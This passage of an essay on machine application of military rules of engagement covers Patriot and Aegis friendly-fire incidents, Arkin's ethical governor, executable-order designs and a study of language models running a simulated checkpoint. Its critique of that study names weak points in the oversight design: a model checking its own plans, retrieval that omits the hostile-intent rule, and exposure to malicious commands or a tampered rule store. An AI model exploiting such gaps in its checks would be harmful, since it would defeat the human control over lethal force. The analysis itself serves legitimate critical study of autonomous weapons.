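Armies with rules still need cases to teach soldiers how to apply them, which gives McDowell some support. Martins quotes W. Hays Parks, who wrote that no "word picture" can replace the judgment of "the man on the scene". The eye-tracking research also fits McDowell's comparison of judgment with perception. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 percent. They had learned to look at what mattered, though some might not have been able to explain how.

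But the researchers could explain the skill. "Look at the hands" is a rule, and instructors now teach cadets to look this way in a few sessions. Martins likewise explains every answer in his vignettes with four rules and whatever the commander has added. In these cases the skill went beyond the rules written so far, but someone might still be able to write better ones.

The same training strengthens John Danaher's objection that a machine could learn from sample cases instead of a written code, since soldiers learn in roughly that way. Engineers testing a program that sorts images into two classes count the same four outcomes as the shooting experiments. If corrected examples are enough to teach a soldier, then soldiers' training gives no reason to think that a machine needs principles stated in words.

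But a program without a soldier's background knowledge would need many more examples than two vignettes, and someone would have to label each one "shoot" or "don't shoot." This is simple when the question is whether someone is holding a gun or a phone, but to label the case of the boy with the box, people would first have to agree on how much doubt is too much to shoot. The program would then apply their answer to every child who ran up to a vehicle.

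Instructors can also find out whether a soldier was right for the wrong reason. Martins wanted them to ask each soldier how he had recognized the situation, since a trainee who holds fire because he has frozen gets the same mark as one who has seen that the object is a phone. A soldier who had practiced on McClung's war games would still know that bullets kill bystanders, but a program trained only on those games would not have learned that.

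## Patriot and Aegis: engagement rules already run by machines

The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against them, have been able to choose and attack targets without an operator's order since the 1980s. Their computers apply engagement rules that engineers wrote by hand, rather than rules learned from examples. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls them human-supervised autonomous weapons because an operator can watch them and step in. The computers only check measurements against conditions and do not reason about law or ROE, which some researchers want later weapons to do.

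### Doctrine statements on a warship

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes, and a ship's crew may not detect it until it is much closer. The Aegis radar can follow more than 100 objects at once, and according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the system is automated from detection to kill.

The crew controls what Aegis does about each object through doctrine statements. These are if-then rules about a track, the radar's record of one object's movement. The conditions concern the track's speed, height, bearing, range and identity. The captain approves the statements and decides when to activate them. The real ones are secret, like most ROE, but a simplified statement, invented here as an illustration, might read:

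> If a track is within 20 nautical miles, on a bearing between west and north, below 1,000 feet, faster than 600 miles an hour, heading for the ship, and does not identify itself as friendly, fire two missiles at it.

An airliner cruising at 35,000 feet fails the height condition, so the ship would not fire at it. A missile skimming the waves meets every condition, and so does a friendly jet that flies low and fast toward the ship with a broken transponder.

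The captain also chooses how much Aegis does when a track meets the conditions. In the most cautious setting, it only recommends shots, and an operator orders each one. In another, it prepares the shot and waits for permission. In the automatic setting, it fires at any track that satisfies an active statement unless someone stops it.

A doctrine statement doesn't have to define hostile intent for every case, because the captain only needs conditions that nothing harmless is likely to meet where his ship is at the time. Susanne Burri defends this kind of restricted use. The captain uses his judgment to set the numbers in those conditions and to decide whether to switch the statement on.

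That decision is difficult in peacetime. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines a US destroyer in the South China Sea that has set Aegis to require an operator's permission. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. Montgomery, a Navy commander, uses the story to argue that policymakers overestimate how much time officers will have. But she acknowledges that China could mistake an accidental shot there for an American attack. A captain who chose the automatic setting would accept that risk every day to protect the ship from a rare attack.

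### The Tornado

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

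When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything slower. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

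In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried its identity, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

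The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended toward its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

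The identification system should still have saved the airmen. A ground station sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have replied in either mode.

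The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the computer fired by itself. The computer's criteria explain the misclassification, which FlightGlobal blamed on the battery's isolation. Because of that isolation, the crew lacked the wider picture that might have shown them the mistake.

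Both countries' investigators found that the crew had followed the ROE. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced discipline. But the British concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The ROE let a crew fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the crew relied on the computer to identify such missiles. A person made the final decision but had almost nothing to base it on except the computer's classification.

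This case comes close to supporting McDowell, since the crew applied the rule correctly and the result was plainly wrong. But nobody's moral views were at issue. Everyone involved wanted to shoot down missiles and spare Tornados, and the inquiry could describe a better rule without an endless list of exceptions.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. On 2 April, a command post had a report of an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare. But in automatic mode the computer needed only a ready launcher to fire, so the first one available fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

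A human gunner told to make ready would have waited for the order to fire. The computer could not take the officer's intent into account. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A separate command for "prepare but do not fire" would have fixed this problem, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it. The standby arrangement had been introduced as a fix after the first accident, and it contributed to the second.

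Accounts differ on what the radar detected. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile, which carries its own seeker, searched there for a target and found White's jet. Tighter classification criteria might have saved White if Central Command was right, but if Hawley was right, the system needed a better test of whether a track was real.

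An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why these rules can be written

Both systems can run on coded rules because their task is unusually simple. They deal with a few kinds of object, and a radar can measure the features that distinguish them, such as speed and height. There are few civilians in the sky around a battle, and most of them are in airliners. The task is defensive and lasts minutes at most. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so destroying it seldom requires anyone to weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage, a question the clerk with the targeting checklist could not settle from any document.

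Two other American weapons show how much the risk of hitting the wrong target depends on the setting. The Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a torpedo moored to the deep ocean floor. Its sonar listened for hostile submarines and ignored surface ships, and it could attack with nobody watching. Work rates that risk as extremely low for CAPTOR because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. LOCAAS was designed to fly up to 70 miles, search an area of land for missile launchers, and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It could search 62 square miles at that distance, and more if the area was closer. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Officials feared that it would hit the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

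People using Aegis have also made terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames the overload of commanders who faced several threats at once near a commercial air route, and he thinks better automation might have prevented the shootdown. That is possible, but it would have depended on the conditions set for firing. A rule that let the system fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship could have led to the same deaths.

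### Why they misfired in Iraq

In 2003 conditions no longer matched those engineers had designed the automatic mode for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine and certainly or probably destroyed each one. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

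Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Because it had only nine real targets, even that low rate meant that two of its 11 engagements, nearly one in five, killed people on its own side. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers at a checkpoint who see thousands of harmless drivers for every bomber. The Defense Science Board added that Patriot's 60 or so units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur somewhere.

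The panel also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Identification was supposed to separate a friendly jet from an enemy missile when speed and direction did not. A friendly jet with a broken transponder sends no reply, just like an enemy without one, and the Patriot rules treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy.

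Patriot crews had good reason not to wait for certainty. Commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted to destroy missiles at high altitude. In a heavy attack, a battery that hesitated over each track might let a missile reach thousands of troops. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic protocol would suit such an attack but was poorly suited to conditions where many friendly aircraft were flying.

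### Putting an operator in charge

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that people can do the job. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After watching the computer be right for weeks, an operator will find it hard to notice the one time it is wrong, and harder still to work out why within a minute.

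Training could help, but prewar training made the problem worse. An Army board criticized it for teaching "rote drills" instead of critical thinking, and Hawley says it left operators no better than the software at handling unusual situations. Crews who had practiced trusting Patriot were likely to trust it under stress, as Martins would have expected. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 Hawley still saw similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He does not oppose automation, and he thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

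Commanders can also move the decision to someone else. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval for each shot. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for approval. Hawley writes that the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

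### Automatic fire under current rules

US policy still leaves the choice of setting largely to commanders. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the 2023 update kept, according to the think tank CNAS (2023). This standard does not specify whether a person must approve each shot. A former official whose office rewrote the directive writes in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed that the original banned autonomous weapons. Hawley has seen how little such a requirement can achieve. For about 20 years, he writes, air defense systems operated under a demand for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and officials would claim to meet it by having someone sit at the console.

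Crews still have trouble telling friends from enemies. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea, fired at two American F/A-18s. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two aviators ejected safely, and the other missed. Hours earlier the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had attacked the ship's group with drones and cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found the shootdown avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. The Patriot inquiries had found much the same problems 20 years earlier.

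ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the spread of modern AI from narrowly bounded systems like these into many more kinds of operation is a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. Drones make even air defense less bounded. The invented doctrine statement allows fire only at tracks above 600 miles an hour, so it would miss a slow, propeller-driven attack drone. If the captain lowers the speed to catch the drone, helicopters and light aircraft meet the condition too. He then has to rely more on identification, which failed to protect the Tornado.

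## Software that checks an attack against the rules, from Arkin's ethical governor to language models

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would do more than Patriot's or Aegis's by checking each attack against the law of armed conflict and the ROE before a robot could fire. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years to survey opinion, design the system and build a prototype. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

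Arkin argued for such robots in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, asking only that they obey the law better than soldiers do. He called his first steps on the software "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusions of his 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

### The test for firing

Arkin called the software an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the weapons and the part of the robot's software that proposes actions. It can block a proposed attack or change the weapon and the aim, but it never proposes one.

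The rules in the governor, which Arkin calls constraints, are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an attack under some condition and comes from the law or the ROE. An obligation requires an attack under some condition and comes from the ROE. Legal constraints stay in the robot's long-term memory, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. The ROE for each mission go into short-term memory.

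Each constraint has a plain-language explanation and a condition in formal logic. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has the condition "target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark". A target is "discriminated" when the robot has identified it with enough certainty.

Suppose the robot has *m* active prohibitions, F₁ to Fₘ, and *n* active obligations, O₁ to Oₙ. Each is true when its condition holds. The governor lets an attack through only if this expression is true:

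> NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR Oₙ)

The software blocks an attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does. It runs this test only while someone has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, military necessity exists, and the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

The second half of the test differs from ordinary ROE, most of which permit force without requiring it. Arkin's robot holds its fire unless it has a duty to attack, so a permission has no effect. A drafter who wants the robot to use a permission must turn it into an obligation. Under the embassy guards' card in Beirut, a guard could spare a lost driver who hit the barrier. A robot obliged to "attack vehicles that breach the barrier" would have to fire at the lost driver too, unless a prohibition covered him.

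### Fighters in a cemetery

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in a simulation. A drone flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. In one of these zones it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The designers had set the rest of the software to attack any enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to block.

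The governor's software first turns the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into statements that are true or false. The target is inside a kill zone, the robot has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks outside the mission area is therefore false, but the prohibition on cultural property is true, because both parts of its condition hold. The test becomes:

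> NOT (false OR true) AND (…) = false

Once a prohibition holds, the expression is false regardless of the obligations. The governor blocks the attack, the drone resumes its mission, and the software reports which constraint stopped the attack.

Holding fire seems right, but the designers had already made most of the judgments behind that decision. The constraint lists buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity, and historic monuments. Whether a cemetery belongs with them is a borderline case of the kind Hart described, and someone settled it by counting the cemetery as a landmark. The designers also chose to protect the area around a landmark, so the rule covers soldiers who are only near one.

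The listed statements include nothing about a funeral. If the soldiers had buried their friend in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and the robot would have attacked, provided that an obligation covered groups of soldiers. If the attack is wrong because these people are burying their dead, the governor reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

The philosopher Don Howard (2023) argues in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* that a drone of this design would have prevented the Kunduz hospital strike. The hospital's coordinates would typically have been among the drone's rules, he says, and it would have held its fire unless a person overrode it. But the gunship took off without the no-strike list, and a drone that did the same would have had to recognize the hospital from the air.

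### Choosing the weapon

In a second simulated case, the drone finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the ROE contain the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", so the attack meets the test. The governor then passes the attack to its damage estimator.

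The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different points of release. It rejects any point from which the blast would break a prohibition, for example by damaging the hospital, and keeps the one that would do the least harm. Then it looks up how much harm the target justifies in a table, using a rating of military necessity from 1 to 5 that people have given the target. The table allows no collateral damage for a target rated 1, low damage for 2, up to medium damage for 3 and 4, and even high damage for 5. If the expected harm is above the limit, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone does not fire.

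The designers invented all the numbers for the demonstration, including the convoy's rating of 2. The estimator found a point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare the hospital and the apartments but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack.

The estimator stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it never considered the drone's four Hellfire missiles. By the designers' figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of neutralizing the convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20 percent chance but could harm them only within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had about a 59 percent chance of success and might have spared the taxi. A commander and his staff could reasonably disagree about whether the bomb's better odds were worth the lives of the people in the taxi, but the estimator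 settled on the bomb because it came before the missiles in the search.

The table also sets no upper limit on civilian harm for targets rated 5, the most important, so excessive civilian harm would never lead the governor to withhold fire on them.

### What the governor is given

The hardest words in the law of armed conflict reach the governor as facts or numbers that other people or other software have supplied:

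| Judgment | What the prototype was given | What it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a combatant? | A classification, with a measure of certainty, and a threshold that people set before the mission | Whether the certainty was above the threshold |
| Is it hostile? | Mission orders that listed enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks as targets | Whether the target was inside a kill zone |
| Is the attack proportionate? | A rating of the target's importance and a table of permitted harm | The expected harm from each weapon and release point |

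Arkin and his colleagues called accurate identification "a major assumption" of the research, but believed engineers would eventually achieve it. Neither case required the drone to judge hostile intent, because both involved a declared enemy. The rest of the logic is simple, and Arkin told Robohub that it "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". This is true of checking a kill zone but not of comparing a convoy with a taxi.

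Howard, who defends Arkin, thinks the difficulty of identification depends on the weapon's job. He gives the example of Britain's Brimstone missile, which in its autonomous mode needs only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles within a limited area. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. Howard accepts the objection that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and thinks this limits where weapons like Arkin's can be used. He would add machine learning, so that robots learn moral habits from experience somewhat as children do.

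Arkin rejects this because the operator of a trained network could not reliably predict what it would do, and the network could not give reasons for its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they make up many of their reasons afterward.

### Schieman's three difficulties

Arkin's argument assumes that a machine can follow the law. Schieman, a philosopher at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2022) that three difficulties make this much harder than it looks.

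A computer instruction specifies an exact condition and an exact act, such as "If the value is 1, write 0". A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations and does not name an act for any of them. Most laws fall somewhere in between. Some laws require an act, some forbid one, and others only permit one, as the castling rule does in chess. Arkin's governor encodes every rule as a prohibition or an obligation with an exact condition, so it cannot represent permissions.

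Laws also contain vague words. One article of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. A strict reading of "reasonable" would forbid a great deal, and a lax one almost nothing. Schieman cites research finding that people judge what is reasonable by social norms, so the meaning may differ between communities. When he tells his young son not to hit people, he intends exceptions for self-defense that he struggles to state exactly. The governor avoids this problem by replacing the words with thresholds and a table.

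Finally, someone who follows the law has to reconcile many rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", and lawyers read this as a ban on assassination, though the sentence alone doesn't make that clear. Schieman also describes ROE that let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be carrying the wounded. The law protects medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. Unmarked vehicles could also be evacuating the wounded, but fighters used them to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle too. A soldier has to understand the purpose of both rules to see why they conflict.

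The governor settles every such conflict in advance, because any prohibition takes priority over any obligation. In the example of the machine gun killing refugees just beyond a no-fire line, the governor would not let the robot fire, however many people were dying. An operator could override the constraint if he was in contact with the robot and understood the situation in time.

### Whether complying is the same as following

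A machine could also learn to comply with the law from examples, without containing any statement of the law. Schieman doubts that this would count as following it. He relies on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who thinks a person follows a rule only if he accepts it and his acceptance explains what he does. Schieman wears shoes while he types, so he complies with a possible rule that typists must wear shoes. He isn't following that rule, because the rule plays no part in why he wears them.

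He applies this to a machine trained on lawful attacks. It would not learn that it must never deliberately attack civilians. At best it would learn something close, perhaps that it should not attack civilians, other things being equal, and nobody could look inside to check which rule it had learned. He adds that trained networks do well on cases like those they have seen but badly on unfamiliar ones.

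The reply, which Schieman himself finds partly persuasive, is that armies need machines that comply with the rules, however the machines reach their decisions. Civilians would be better off if such machines killed fewer of them than soldiers do.

I think the reply is right about what matters to the people at risk, and Boghossian's definition does not by itself give an army a reason to reject a machine that complies. Schieman's practical worry is stronger. A machine that has only matched past cases may go wrong on the next one, as the man who wrote 1004 did.

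Arkin's written rules only partly remove this worry. The governor may store "Do not attack civilians" as an exact sentence, but the robot would probably use a trained network to decide who is a civilian. An engineer could read the rule and still not know how the robot would apply it.

### Orders as code, with officers' approval

Other researchers have tried to put the rules into a machine's orders. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed adding no-fly zones, time limits and requirements for permission to a robot's mission orders, which would let people supervise the robot without constant contact.

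Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, extend the idea with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under AULA, an armed force would register each autonomous system and attach its ROE, targeting directives and mission plan as legal documents that a computer can execute. A planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with exact rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Before the system acted, a software check would allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. For some classes of attack, each designated officer would have a separate check, and the system could use force only if all the required officers' checks allowed it.

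Blycha and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. An onboard chip checks each maneuver against the plan, even when the drone has lost contact, and the drone's authority lapses when it reaches limits the planner has set. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

The design would help investigators by recording who approved each attack, under which orders and on what data. It would also force allies to write down their national caveats, some of which have never appeared on NATO's lists. But a rescue drone mostly needs rules about where it may fly. Blycha and colleagues also want to turn the "commander's intent" into executable clauses, but they do not show what exact condition a chip could test for that intent or for excessive harm. Several approvals would not have helped much at Minab if every officer had relied on the same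 old record.

US policy does not rule out such a design. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment. An officer who approves executable ROE before a mission has exercised some judgment, but the directive does not say whether that is enough. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to update the directive within 90 days. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November, found no public evidence that it had done so.

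Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose giving machines more freedom. A commander would state his purpose and limits and let the machine choose how to act within them, as many Western armies do with junior officers. But they mark commander's intent as only partly applicable to machines, and mutual trust as not applicable. A lieutenant given a short statement of purpose fills in the rest from years of shared training, which the machine lacks.

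### A language model at a checkpoint

Language models offer a way to give a machine rules without translating them into logic. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge of a simulated checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. They wrote ten ROE in plain English, plus ten rules about procedure and ten about what each machine could do. The first ROE forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Others require the system to identify unknown people before escalating, to try de-escalation first, and to keep watching if someone's intent is ambiguous.

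When a command or alert arrives, a search program picks the three rules worded most like it. The language model receives those rules, the command or alert, and each machine's current position, and returns a list of instructions for the machines. The same model, given a different prompt, then checks the plan against the rules and later checks whether the machines carried it out.

Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to four small open models, which ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of missions that the judge counted as successes.

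| Type of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Restoring coverage | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Conflict with a rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Gemma, the smallest model, also succeeded on every command when the standard required exact compliance with the rules. LLaMA's overall score fell from 80 to 70 percent under this stricter standard.

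These results provide very little evidence about the use of force. None of the ten commands involved force, so no model had to decide whether sensor evidence had confirmed hostile intent. The command meant to test disobedience was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which conflicts with a procedural rule that every gate must keep a guard. Ten successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

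The search program may be a bigger weakness than the models. In Solanki and colleagues' example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the program retrieves three rules, on inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and restricted zones. It does not retrieve the rule on hostile intent, presumably because that rule shares few words with the alert. The model would then have to decide what to do about the vehicle without seeing the rule on when it may use force. Schieman's point about reconciling rules applies here, since a system cannot reconcile rules it has not been shown. There are only thirty short rules, so a designer could give the model all of them.

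The judge is a weak safeguard too. A model that misreads "hostile intent" when it plans will probably misread it the same way when it checks the plan. Solanki and colleagues cite research in which strong language models agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time, but it was about ordinary conversation. They acknowledge that an enemy might manipulate the system with malicious commands or tamper with its store of rules.

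Speed also matters, because the truck in Beirut took less than seven seconds to get from the road to the building. Gemma took 4.17 seconds on average from command to completed mission, and Qwen took 6.79. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but a rule that requires the system to keep watching when intent is ambiguous would use up some of the time saved.

### Scoring a weapon's conduct

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a program called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it.

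Arkin has worked on the problem under a DARPA contract. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose simulating many variations of a mission, including the old case of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, and scoring the weapon's behavior in each. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal. A score of 1 means minimal compliance with the law, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers show percentage improvements over that. Letters mark other merits, such as taking extra care to spare civilians or declining a lawful but dishonorable attack.

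This approach works whatever software the weapon uses, so evaluators could score a governor, a trained network and a language model on the same missions. It also shifts attention from whether the weapon contains the right rules to whether it behaves well.

But the lawyer who defines a score of 1 has to decide how much harm to the people in the taxi is lawful, and the survey of officers and academics found wide disagreement about such questions. A percentage improvement is easy to understand for a weapon that hits fewer protected buildings, but it is much harder to say what would make one lawful decision about the taxi 20 percent better than another.

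### Reading the words instead of defining them

In their objection, Purves and colleagues assumed that a computer needs a discrete list of instructions, so people would have to spell out every open word in a rule before a machine could use it. The objection fails in that form, because a language model can apply the same sentence that appears on a soldier's card to a description of a case without definitions of "hostile" or "reasonable". Language models also resolve part of Schieman's complaint about learned compliance, because the rule is written in words and a commander can change it without retraining the system.

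The objection then becomes that the model may misread the words. Researchers could test this on clear cases by describing several hundred encounters on which experienced officers agree, then changing details that should matter and details that should not, as Martins did with the boy who carried a box and the boy who stole sunglasses. A reliable model would change its answer only when a relevant detail changed. Solanki and colleagues did not run such a test, which would need human graders or at least a judge other than the model itself.

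In unclear cases there may be no agreed answer to test against. The soldiers who watched Aqilah Hikmat's car in Wardak disagreed about the danger. A model's answer would match some of their judgments and not others, and nobody could call the mismatch an error in reading the rule. McDowell would say that such cases call for someone who sees the situation rightly. A researcher who agreed with him would still have to choose whose perception to test against.

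Putting one model in many weapons would also remove the disagreement that sometimes saves people. The platoon leader in Wardak called a cease-fire because he judged the danger differently from his men. If every weapon in the platoon had run the same model, all would probably have made the same mistake.

A designer could reduce this risk by letting the model's reading of a word open to interpretation block an attack but never authorize one, much as Arkin's prohibitions do. A person or an exact rule would still have to supply the reason to fire. The model would then mistakenly block fire on some real attackers. If one of them drove a truck through the wire at a gate, people in the building behind the gate could be killed or injured.
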